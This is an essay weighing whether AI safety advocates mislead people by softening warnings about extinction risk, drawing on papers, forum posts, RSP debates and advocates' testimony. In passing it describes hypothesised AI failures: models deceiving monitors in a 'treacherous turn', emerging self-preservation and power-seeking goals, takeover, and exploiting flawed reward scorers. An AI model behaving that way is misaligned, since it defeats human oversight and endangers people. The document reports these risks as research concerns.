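# Is it dishonest to soften warnings about AI risk? The objections and the replies

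## What softened messaging is and why people used it

Softened messaging about AI risk means warning about milder or nearer-term dangers than the one that most worries the speaker. Its opposite, candid messaging, means stating that main worry plainly, even when it is human extinction. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether softened messaging is dishonest.

Suppose a machine learning researcher named Dana thinks advanced AI will more likely than not kill everyone. Her department asks her for a talk on AI safety, and she spends forty minutes on image recognition, explaining how a car's vision system can miss a stop sign with snow on it, why more training data hasn't fixed the problem, and which experiments might help. Everything she says is true, but she never mentions extinction. A graduate student leaves thinking that AI safety is mostly about getting cars to read signs, and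 that it would make a decent thesis. Dana's critics say she knowingly misled the student. Her defenders say that she told no lies and picked a real problem her audience could work on, and that the audience wouldn't have listened to a talk about human extinction.

Extinction risk here means the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Many writers prefer the broader term "existential risk", which also covers futures where people survive but permanently lose the chance of a good life. The usual account of how AI could cause extinction involves loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, though in principle they could lose control of a system that leaves them alive. Robustness, Dana's topic, is the ability of a machine learning system to behave well on unusual or hostile inputs. Her talk uses near-term framing, which means making the case for AI safety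 based on harms from current systems or ones expected soon. She chose robustness because she guesses that it falls inside the Overton window, the range of views a speaker can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme, and that extinction falls outside it.

### Why advocates expected ridicule

In the 2010s that was a reasonable guess. In March 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, told a San Francisco conference that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He also made the comparison in writing, this time about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, and added that nobody had even landed on Mars yet.

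That summer the White House held four symposia on AI. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, watched all of them. In *Transcript*, an interview with two AI safety researchers, Conn (2016) recalled that speaker after speaker insisted that the talks should stick to short-term issues. When the same speakers then described their own research, they brought up control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought mattered for advanced systems as well.

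Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, made the point about status more bluntly. He said in a New York Times article that the people who shared Elon Musk's fears were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists, worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument." A few prominent critics don't necessarily represent the field, and many researchers may have privately held milder or more sympathetic views. But advocates who wanted machine learning researchers to take up safety work needed critics like these to listen, and it seemed that they would dismiss anyone who raised extinction as an outsider.

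In *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018), the blogger who quoted Etzioni argued that machine learning researchers see themselves as scientists and will probably scoff at a philosopher who calls their science dangerous. The post therefore advised leaving out the "philosophical and existential weeds" and building the case on problems that researchers can work on and test now. The first item on its list of good examples was a 2016 paper.

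### What the technical papers disclosed

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and their running example was an office cleaning robot.

If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase, because its objective (the formal score it tries to maximize) doesn't include avoiding vases. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision. In both cases the designer wrote down the wrong objective. A designer can also know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. For example, the robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep lost phones, but no owner wants to be asked about every object on the floor. The remaining two problems come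 from learning. A robot that experiments with mopping might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and habits that a robot learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory. Engineers call that last problem distributional shift, and it is the part of the paper closest to Dana's talk.

Amodei and colleagues explained why they did not focus on catastrophe. Public discussion of accidents had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective. In their view, "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They still acknowledged the scenarios in a later section, where they named organizations that studied them, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit devoted to the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. They described their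 own practical work as likely to be useful against both short- and long-term risks. Their conclusion called the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge."

A reader who finished the paper therefore knew that some people feared superintelligence, where to read about it, and that the six authors saw a connection. The reader could not learn from the paper how likely any of them thought a catastrophe was.

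Dario Amodei, the first author, gave reasons for the framing that were not tactical. He told Conn that his interest began with brittle systems he had seen up close: speech recognizers that did well on clean recordings of unaccented Americans and terribly on anyone else, and a Google photo classifier that labeled people of color as gorillas. He had read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned early about superintelligence, and found them thought-provoking. But he believed that researchers should, for now, work on the kinds of systems that exist, and that this would better prepare them for the stranger scenarios if those arrived.

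A year later he said much the same to an interviewer who was looking into superintelligence risk. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he thought safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning even for someone who ignored the long term, because experiments would then show whether it was working. He also said the danger would be much greater if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, came soon. He had little reason to play down the long-term danger to this interviewer but still made the case for near-term work, which suggests that he meant it as a research method and not only as a way to present the research. This is one author's account of himself, and it isn't evidence of what the other five thought.

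The second paper is harder to classify. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the field into four problems: robustness, monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (giving systems the right goals) and systemic safety (using machine learning to make the systems' surroundings safer, for example against cyberattacks). Its examples came from ordinary engineering and included the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, and stop signs that are tilted or half hidden.

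Yet they defined their subject on the first page as research with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks" (long-tail risks are rare events with extreme effects). Later they warned that people might cede too much control to models, that advanced systems might learn to deceive their monitors, and that unintended goals such as self-preservation or power-seeking might emerge. In an appendix, they rated each problem by how much progress on it would reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes." Neither "extinction" nor "existential risk" appears in the text or the appendices, although one work in the reference list has "Human Existential Safety" in its title. Readers who know the subject would take "permanent catastrophe" to mean extinction, but a newcomer might picture a very bad accident.

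Robustness was relevant to the risk from powerful AI. Engineers often train one network to score the behavior of another, which learns to do whatever raises its score. If the scorer makes mistakes on some unusual inputs, training rewards the second network for finding and exploiting them, so a scorer that lacks robustness can teach a powerful system the wrong goal. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues rated both of their robustness problems two out of three for importance and all three monitoring problems three out of three. If Dana had read the appendix, she would have known that her topic was not the one most relevant to her fear.

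In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence of posts that argued for reducing existential risk with measurable problems, experiments and peer review, the ordinary tools of machine learning research. In the fifth post, they explained with unusual frankness that the 2021 paper was written for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk." They then went through many of the same research areas again, this time including the reasons related to existential risk that the paper had left out.

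The difference shows in how each treats honesty and power-seeking. In 2021 the stated reason for making models honest was that people can monitor an honest model more effectively. In 2022 it was the risk of a "treacherous turn", in which a model deceives people about its plans and carries them out once nobody can stop it. Power-seeking got one sentence in the paper, but in the post it was a separate research area, listed first, with a warning that misaligned systems could "permanently disempower humanity."

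So the fuller reasons were public, on a forum where people who already cared about existential risk would find them. An academic who had read only the paper had no particular reason to look for them. The post also gives only Hendrycks's reasons, and his three co-authors may have had different worries. Softened messaging is a gap between what a speaker says and what the speaker most fears, so it is harder to identify in joint work, where each author may fear something different.

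### Five forms of softening

"Softening" covers several things that Dana might do, and they are not equally easy to defend.

She might *replace the topic*. Asked why AI safety matters, she talks only about stop signs, so the listener leaves with an answer that isn't hers. Or she might *put the mild topic first*, opening with stop signs and getting to extinction in the last ten minutes or in next month's lecture. How much this softens the message depends on how many people are still listening by then.

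In *understating the size of the risk*, Dana does mention extinction, but she calls it a remote possibility that nobody should rule out, while privately putting the odds above even. This is the closest of the five forms to ordinary lying, because she conveys a probability she doesn't believe. In *staying silent*, she makes no claim about danger. She presents her results on snowy signs, offers no view on why safety matters, and lets the student supply one.

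The last form, *second-best advocacy*, is arguing for a policy one thinks achievable while preferring a stronger one. Dana wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, but she asks a senator for mandatory safety tests. She can tell the senator that she would like more, or let the senator assume that tests would satisfy her.

*Concrete Problems* looks most like putting the mild topic first, since it names the extreme scenarios and then sets them aside. *Unsolved Problems* doesn't fit any one form well. It discusses long-term risk rather than omitting or replacing it, but in words so general that an outsider would hardly guess what one of its authors had in mind. Following the advice in *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* amounts to replacing the topic, at least for someone who mainly fears extinction.

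That condition matters because many people don't meet it. Suppose Dana falls ill and a colleague, Tom, gives her talk from her notes. Tom works on self-driving cars, worries about crashes, and rarely thinks about extinction. He says exactly what Dana would have said, but he has softened nothing. Because the two transcripts would be identical, we can only tell the talks apart with evidence of what the speaker believes, such as the 2022 post provides for Hendrycks.

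Many real people are like Tom. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh objected that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude committed safety researchers who approach the field from other angles, and may lead the public to think that the field deals with nothing else. Merve Hickok runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), she complained that money flowing to the opposing AI camps had polarized the field just when the technology's effects on civil rights needed more attention. It would be a mistake to read her concern about civil rights as a coded warning about extinction.

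### From 2016 to 2026

Some people spoke plainly the whole time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were warning about superintelligence before any of the papers above came out, and for about a decade wealthy donors paid for efforts to make elite institutions take existential risk seriously. After 2023, many more people joined in, and they addressed different audiences.

- **2016.** Ng makes his Mars comparison in March. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears in June.
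- **2018.** *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* recommends the near-term framing outright.
- **2021.** *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* appears, with long-term risk in general terms and no mention of extinction.
- **2022.** *Pragmatic AI Safety* gives the existential reasons for much of the same research, to readers who already share the concern.
- **2023.** New models such as GPT-4 lead some researchers to expect advanced AI sooner, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about it in public. Yudkowsky calls in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic join hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opens a forum on AI by asking the guests for their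 probability of doom.
- **2024.** MIRI, in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, reports that it has put policy and candid public communication ahead of research.
- **2026.** Safety groups take the extinction warning to mass audiences. By April, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to produce online content about AI safety, and a fellowship in Berkeley was training video makers whose usual subjects included romance novels and climate change. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, told them how he starts conversations with strangers in bars and airports: "I think we might all die." Some of the videos that these groups pay for still leave the worst forecasts out, and cover how fast AI is improving or how existing systems have misbehaved.

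## The objection that softened messaging misleads

Suppose Dana asks the senator for mandatory safety tests and never mentions the worldwide halt she would prefer. The senator may well conclude that tests would satisfy people who worry about AI. In an October 2023 post called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour accused much of the AI safety community of causing this kind of mistake on purpose.

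### The argument, step by step

When Leahy and Alfour discussed pauses with safety researchers, investors, businesspeople and politicians, they kept hearing that stopping would be best but wasn't going to happen. They were told that anyone who asked for it would look extreme and then be ignored on the smaller measures that might pass. On this reasoning, it is better to push the smaller measures and keep quiet about the rest, without ever telling an outright lie.

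Their post is an angry one and doesn't lay its case out in order, but the argument comes to this:

1. Many people in AI safety privately believe that all progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) should already have stopped, and that if it doesn't stop, there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies.
2. In public they endorse something milder, and they do it more loudly than they state this belief, if they state it at all.
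3. Their listeners predictably come to believe something false: that the AI safety community thinks there is an acceptable way to carry on.
4. The people who do call for a stop then look like a fringe, so speaking plainly costs them more.
5. It is wrong to cause false beliefs about so grave a matter in order to keep one's influence, even with good intentions.
6. So people who think that AGI progress should stop ought to say so publicly.

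Leahy and Alfour call softened messaging lying. Some readers objected that an omission isn't a lie, and Alfour replied in a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, but the argument only needs the weaker claim that softened messaging misleads people. The most popular reply to the original post also recommended "misleading" over "lying", then raised a harder problem, which is that advocating a second-best policy doesn't have to mislead anyone. For example, a campaigner who wants a $20 minimum wage can push for $15 because it might pass. Nobody would call that dishonest unless the campaigner misrepresented the preference for $20 somewhere else.

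Whether softened messaging misleads depends on what listeners already assume. Most people assume that a wage campaigner would accept more than the amount requested if offered it. The senator has no reason to assume that Dana wants more than safety tests, because asking for them doesn't sound like the request of someone who wants to shut down the most advanced part of an industry. The wage example shows that Dana could ask for tests honestly, but not that she could do so without telling the senator what else she wants.

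Some people who disliked the post's tone still agreed that softened messaging harms those who speak plainly. Leahy and Alfour said people had often told them that they were a minority voice and that most of the community disagreed with stopping. People who privately agreed with them but kept quiet made that easier to believe. They told readers who felt stuck in the Overton window, "YOU ARE the Overton window." In the published dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, the participant OliviaJ agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make honesty harder for others. But OliviaJ thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong frames and, since moving to Washington, had become more sympathetic to people who work with government.

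### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

Leahy and Alfour's main example was only a month old. In September 2023 a group now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. The group was then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had founded. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* proposed that each AI developer specify how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying its models or making them more capable without better protections.

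Anthropic already had such a policy. It named test results that would put a model in a more dangerous class. The security goal for that class was that criminals should be unlikely to be able to steal the model, and even a hostile state should find stealing it expensive. If a model reached the class before Anthropic had the required protections, the company would pause. Before going beyond that class, it would have to define the next one, publish the definition and get its board's approval.

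Leahy and Alfour thought this gave the public the impression that companies could scale responsibly and so had no need to stop, which many of the policies' supporters didn't believe. They complained that safety people endorsed the policies much more vocally than they expressed their private view that progress should stop. They also wrote that Dario Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. And they objected to ARC calling its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

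Commenters on the post disagreed about that last phrase. One, who was friendly with many of the groups under attack, argued that calling something a middle ground doesn't imply that there are no better options. Another answered that the phrase still loosely suggested that no sensible person would aim for a pause, and that ARC hadn't given any argument against pausing. The first commenter then claimed only that the phrase didn't *strongly* imply this, and agreed that ARC should have noted that its conclusion wasn't entirely obvious.

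In the current version of its proposal, METR says it expects voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI." Anyone who reads that far will know that METR doesn't consider company promises enough. But the sentence points toward regulation, and a reader could easily finish it without suspecting that anyone behind the proposal would have preferred to stop.

Safety researchers disagreed about the policies themselves as well as about how to describe them. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), an Alignment Forum topic page edited that October, lists posts called "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong." Some supporters evidently thought the policies were good and were not hiding a preference for something else.

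### What Christiano and Karnofsky said about a pause

Leahy and Alfour accused Christiano by name of "the loudest silence." They added that anyone who thought AGI progress should stop in a saner world could easily prove them wrong by saying so in public.

Christiano replied in the comments that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He linked to *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), which he had written the week before, after several people asked him where he stood. In it, he said that AI developers were not prepared to work with very powerful systems and that "the safest action in an ideal world would be pausing immediately." He thought a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce the risk more than even very good scaling policies could.

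He backed the policies anyway, because he thought very good ones might cut the risk tenfold and that they would make effective regulation more likely. He was uneasy about their name. He granted that it was reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not being "responsible", and he thought it would be bad if the word gave people a false sense of security.

Three days later Holden Karnofsky published *We're Not Ready*. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and had spent months helping to get scaling policies adopted. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky (2023) put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if companies developed the technology soon and on something like the current path. One heading began, "If it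 were all up to me, the world would pause now." He had in mind a pause in general improvements to AI capabilities, the most useful hardware and the relevant algorithms, which might last for decades with occasional small steps forward. He called responsible scaling policies a compromise with people who had different views.

Neither man quite fits Leahy and Alfour's description of someone who wants a stop and settles for less only because a stop is infeasible. Both feared that a campaign for a pause might win something worse than no pause. Christiano thought that if only Western countries paused, and they kept producing hardware, AI development might move to places with laxer rules and later catch up faster. Karnofsky thought a pause by executive order would be bad because the next administration would probably overturn it. But he thought a US law against training models larger than the current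 best, with broad public support, would probably be good even before other countries joined. He said he had very low confidence in both judgments.

Other people Leahy and Alfour had in mind may not have held the belief in the first premise. The commenter who was friendly with the criticized groups said many of them thought policies short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%. They might still wish the world would slow down, but they would deny that everyone faces a greater than 10% chance of death unless all AGI progress stops.

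The evidence favors Christiano and Karnofsky on the charge that they hid their views. Leahy and Alfour had asked for a public statement, and Christiano and Karnofsky had each made one by the end of the month. Christiano's estimates of the danger were also circulating widely. An ARC employee reported in the comments that a truck had been circling London's Parliament Square, playing a video of Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. The truck belonged to a campaign against responsible scaling by Control AI, a group whose director also worked at Conjecture.

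The public may still have been misled. Both men wrote their posts because people had asked them to clarify, which suggests their advocacy hadn't made their views clear. Karnofsky admitted that his lack of active advocacy might "be confused with opposition to outcomes I actually support," which is the same kind of false belief that Leahy and Alfour complained about. These statements, like the 2022 post in which Hendrycks gave his fuller reasons, appeared on forums for people who already followed AI risk. A legislator who had only heard about "responsible scaling" would probably never see them.

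Another commenter, who had also written in favor of the policies, said that if a magic button could stop all AGI progress for 50 years, he "would absolutely press that button." He was happy to say so himself, but he didn't think it was very important to get everyone else to say it publicly. Leahy and Alfour thought it was. The two sides disagreed here about what people owe their audience, not about what anyone believed.

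### Soares's test

Leahy and Alfour wanted people to say what they thought about stopping. Two years later Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, proposed a test that is mostly about the danger. According to Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, and his replies to its readers, a speaker should have "straightforwardly named the key issue" and conveyed how dire they think it is. He gave examples of sentences that pass:

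- "The race towards superintelligence is ridiculously risky", from a speaker who adds that humanity shouldn't be doing it.
- "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death."

And of sentences that fail:

- "[I]t'd be bad if AIs were used to enable terrorists to make bioweapons", which the speaker presents as something we can all agree on.
- "In some unlikely but extreme cases, these companies put civilization at risk", from a speaker who goes on to say that the companies should manage those risks.

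The last two fail only when the speaker thinks the danger from superintelligence is pressing or substantial. Tom, who gave Dana's talk from her notes and rarely thinks about extinction, could say the sentence about bioweapons and pass, but Dana couldn't. She would also fail if she gave her talk on stop signs or told the senator that extinction is a remote possibility. She could ask the senator for tests and pass, as long as she also said she expects advanced AI to kill everyone. She wouldn't strictly have to mention the halt, so in this respect Soares asks for less than Leahy and Alfour do.

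Dana can pass the test without being rude or frightening the senator as much as she can. Soares said she could tell him he needn't agree and offer to work with him where their interests overlap. Passing also doesn't depend on conduct, so someone building superintelligence can pass by saying that, ideally, every AI company in the world, including their own, would have to shut down.

The objection is harder to apply to vague language. Soares had friends who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that he described as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction. A commenter replied that the people they knew who had worked on the bill were happy to say it was ridiculous that AI companies faced no constraints that might "help mitigate extreme risks from their work." Soares thought even this fell short, because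 it lets the speaker "pretend the risks are tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday." "Extreme risks" has the same weakness as "permanent catastrophes" in the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Soares believed that such vagueness had misled politicians. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would set America behind China, and JD Vance, who said that it would entrench the biggest technology companies. Soares inferred that politicians had seen the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry. He may be right, but they could have said the same things if they had understood the warning about extinction and not believed it.

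A harder problem is that some people's honest view is complicated. One commenter put the risk at about 25% and said they couldn't honestly tell the public "this is ridiculous and should stop", because a movement to stop AI might make many possible futures much worse. They compared this to leftists in Iran saying the same of the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. Another commenter replied that people with views like this often end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive, and leave out that they would stop if they could. The first commenter agreed that this was an easy mistake, admitted having made it, and said they were now trying to include their wish that people just wouldn't build AI.

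### How common the gap was

The objection depends on a claim about people's private opinions, which outsiders can't easily check. Much of the evidence comes from people who say they have heard those opinions themselves.

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote that many other organizations were taking a pragmatic, coalition-building approach. It claimed that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private, but "in public, they say the watered-down version of the message." MIRI named no organization, gave no numbers, and didn't specify what these people agreed with. MIRI believes that smarter-than-human AI built with present methods would kill everyone and that governments should shut down frontier development worldwide. Someone could accept the first claim but doubt that a shutdown is the best response. MIRI also had a reason to see a gap between private and public views, since it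 was explaining why it planned to speak bluntly when it thought others weren't.

The most specific account came from the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that works on AI safety. In July 2026 he wrote that almost all the think tanks whose members talked freely with him about existential risk obscured the subject in public, and he included his own. When CeSIA redesigned its website, someone had persuaded his team to remove the page about risks, and he had come to think that removing it was a mistake. He also regretted removing a detailed explanation of the risks from the campaign materials for international "red lines" on AI.

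His best example involved around ten civil society organizations, most of which had signed that campaign's appeal. They wrote a joint submission to an international consultation, and the final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The drafters saw the document as a way to gain access to officials. They worried that senior officials who doubted a named risk would dismiss the letter before reading the rest. CeSIA's head spent two weeks deciding whether to sign and pushed for the text to name the risks. CeSIA eventually declined and sent its own submission, which named them. He still described the others as thoughtful people who had made a defensible bet about a particular audience.

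This is better evidence than MIRI's because it describes particular decisions and because some of it counts against him, such as his admission that his own website left out the risks. But he was arguing that the field should put more of its money and people into advocacy, which is what CeSIA does, and he acknowledged that interest. His claim about "almost all" think tanks also covers only those whose staff already discussed existential risk freely with him, so it isn't evidence about organizations whose staff had no such worries.

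The same difficulty affects a count he reported. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, fewer than 1% explicitly discussed existential risk, while about 7% raised loss-of-control concerns. He took the lower figure as a sign of self-censorship. That may be part of the explanation, but some organizations may not have mentioned extinction because they were not worried about it.

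In Washington, testimony about AI risk mostly concerns bioweapons. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post had talked with a number of people in AI policy while evaluating a grant. The commenter guessed that most people who argued for regulation by warning about AI-designed bioweapons believed in that danger but worried more about an AI takeover, and that they chose bioweapons because officials would take the subject more seriously. The commenter didn't consider this lying, but found it worrying that advisers who expected superintelligence within a few years weren't telling the government so.

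The commenter also said that established policy people were wary of newcomers, who might make a bad impression on congressional staff and spoil a good proposal for anyone who raised it later. This wariness might spread the silence, because it gives each person in the field a reason to discourage others from saying anything strange. In a discussion on *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a technical researcher outside the policy field similarly reported that the policy professionals they met were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction risk or a pause. The researcher invited insiders to disagree, and the commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post admitted having far less experience with government than the policy people being criticized.

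Soares gave an example from a dinner with an elected official. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start to wipe people out in as little as three years. According to Soares, the guests told him afterwards that they were surprised, and they spoke more bluntly at later meetings. That change is a good sign that they had been holding back, but this was one dinner, and Soares couldn't share the details others would need to check the story.

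Judging whether someone's softened message misleads requires comparing what they said with what they believed, and public records show only what they said. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, answered "I don't know", called it a really difficult question, and recommended tests, audits and tracking where large amounts of computing power go. Commenters on Leahy and Alfour's post had to guess what Matheny believed, and they read his answer differently. One thought that it misrepresented his beliefs and would leave people badly misinformed about expert opinion. Another watched the video and concluded that the senator had ended by asking about timing, so Matheny's uncertainty was also about timing. A third pointed out that the question had included the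 word "apocalyptic" and thought that Matheny had avoided it without actively misleading anyone.

Some readers' doubts about Soares's post were narrower than they first appear. Soares had suggested that people who debate whether the risk is 25% or 90% sound unsure in front of officials, and forget that they all think the situation is reckless. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, doubted that this effect was big. He said he knew nobody who failed to speak with the courage of their convictions to audiences like elected officials "for this kind of reason." As another commenter noted, this leaves open whether he knew people who held back for other reasons. Another critic of Soares's explanation guessed that people sounded uncertain mainly because they feared their real position was unpalatable. If so, people did sound less convinced than they were, as Soares claimed,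 but for a different reason.

A better reason for doubt is that safety experts don't share a single private view to hide. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Three wanted to slow AI development in some way, and three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, including Nora Belrose, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and worried more about extreme inequality.

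They disagreed about messaging too. Four thought some people in AI safety pushed views that were too extreme or weird. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic criticized Conjecture for opposing sensible proposals, such as responsible scaling policies, because they didn't go far enough. David Krueger thought the community was too scared to use sensational phrases such as "AI might take over", which he considered clear and attention-grabbing.

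If an organization employs people who disagree this much, a mild public statement may be a fair compromise between their views. McLean's interviews make that explanation more plausible but don't show how often it is correct. He chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so the sample probably overstates how divided the field was. Nobody from MIRI was available. He also warned that when he reported three people as holding a view, the other fourteen hadn't necessarily rejected it, because not every topic came up in every interview. Many of his interviewees spoke under their own names, so any who softened their views in public may have done the same in the interviews.

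The testimony is good evidence that the gap existed but poor evidence of how common it was. The head of CeSIA, the commenter who admitted leaving out the wish to stop, and Hendrycks were all describing their own behavior and had no obvious reason to invent it. The claims about "many people" come largely from those who want blunter messaging and talk mostly with others in the same circles. Their critics had interests too. Karnofsky had a financial stake in two AI companies, and some of Christiano's defenders worked for him.

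A survey could do better if it compared what people believe with what they say. McLean cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which 2,704 machine learning researchers gave a median 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. That figure covers machine learning researchers in general, most of whom don't advise governments, and it isn't compared with their public statements. Researchers would have to ask policy staff anonymously what they most fear and what they would do about it, then compare the answers with what the same people had told officials.

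## The objection that softened messaging wastes credibility

People usually soften a warning to protect their credibility. Soares thinks they lose more trust by holding back than by speaking plainly. He could be right even if softened messaging is honest, because his claim is about how listeners react.

### How a mild warning could cost trust

In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares listed problems with raising a milder concern in place of the one that motivates the speaker. The milder concern is often no more palatable, and raising it takes up time. Doing so also confuses people who are trying to understand the situation, makes enemies of people who agree about the larger danger but dislike the smaller proposal, and sets off listeners' "bullshit detectors." In a later comment, he added that it "spends down future credibility."

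Suppose Dana tells the senator that terrorists could use AI to design a virus. He asks why she wants to regulate AI companies, when the government could make DNA suppliers check their orders more carefully. Dana would welcome this idea if she mainly feared viruses, but her main fear is superintelligence, and checking DNA orders does nothing about that. So she steers the conversation back to AI models and can't quite explain why. Soares predicted this problem in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online companion to his book with Yudkowsky. He wrote that arguments a speaker considers secondary tend to sound "off" for the same reasons the speaker considers them secondary. The senator will decide that Dana is either confused or hiding something, and he won't want to rely on her.

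This should happen less often if Dana thinks that AI-designed viruses are a serious danger and extinction is a worse one. Soares had heard that many people in Washington really care about bioweapons. He asked whether the same people would still put bioweapons first if everyone already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal, and he bet that they wouldn't. But even if he is right, they could make a good case about bioweapons, since a person can argue well for their second priority.

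Listeners may also notice a mismatch between a grave fear and a small request. Soares asked why people who believed everyone was going to die would propose a law requiring annual reports, and said this would "practically be fishy." The senator can only notice the mismatch if he knows what Dana fears, perhaps because she signed the 2023 statement on extinction. One commenter thought Soares was describing normal politics. Climate campaigners accept subsidies for solar power although they want far deeper cuts in emissions, and few people conclude the campaigners don't believe in climate change. But those campaigners usually ask for the deeper cuts as well, so Dana's small request will look strangest if it's the only one she makes.

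People can notice the same mismatch between a speaker's fears and actions. Shlegeris thought it was hard to convince outsiders that the situation was crazy when so many AI safety people worked at AI companies. Another commenter argued that people who won't call AI developers evil will seem not to believe their own warnings, since parents denounce anyone who threatens their children. Several readers disagreed, including an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who said that radicals often hurt the causes they support. A different commenter pointed out that climate protesters who glue themselves to roads show great conviction but don't seem to have won much support for climate policy. Similarly, the senator might believe Dana is sincere and still think she's wrong.

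Understating the risk can also backfire. If Dana says extinction is unlikely but would be so terrible that we should prepare for it anyway, she is using an argument that people hear constantly and have learned to ignore. Philosophers call an extreme version of it Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward that you have almost no chance of receiving. A commenter read the replies to blog posts critical of effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, and found many people who thought the movement's case about AI had this form and resented it. Soares agreed that the small-chance argument was doing "a bunch of damage."

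Dana risks her future credibility when she changes her message. If she spends a year talking about viruses and then tells the senator that everyone is on track to die, he may suspect that she hid her real view the first time, or that she raised the stakes because the first warning didn't work. She may have honestly changed her mind because AI improved a great deal over the year. Many people did change their minds after 2023, but the senator has no easy way to tell whether Dana is one of them.

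Even if he never becomes suspicious, Dana has used up a meeting. Soares thought there might not be time to spend many years easing people from familiar problems up to superintelligence.

An organizer at PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, first tried to recruit people through other concerns. The organizer expected them to come to care about extinction risk later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI got the organizers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, but there was "literally zero uptake." Its media campaigns about copyright got little attention either. After about a year, the organizer decided to make extinction risk the main message of everything, including a protest over Google DeepMind's broken safety commitments.

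This testimony is useful because the organizer started out believing in the gradual approach. But nobody tried an extinction message on the same artists, who might have ignored that too. The artists didn't respond to the gradual approach, but as far as the organizer could tell, they weren't suspicious of PauseAI.

### What one dinner can show

Soares's main example is the dinner in late 2024 at which an elected official told a table of cautious guests that he worried more about superintelligence than about Iranian nuclear material. In Soares's retelling in the online companion, the guests had brought up AI-assisted terrorists, so either a detail changed or he was thinking of more than one evening. He also wrote there that softened messaging had backfired "on various occasions", but he described only this one.

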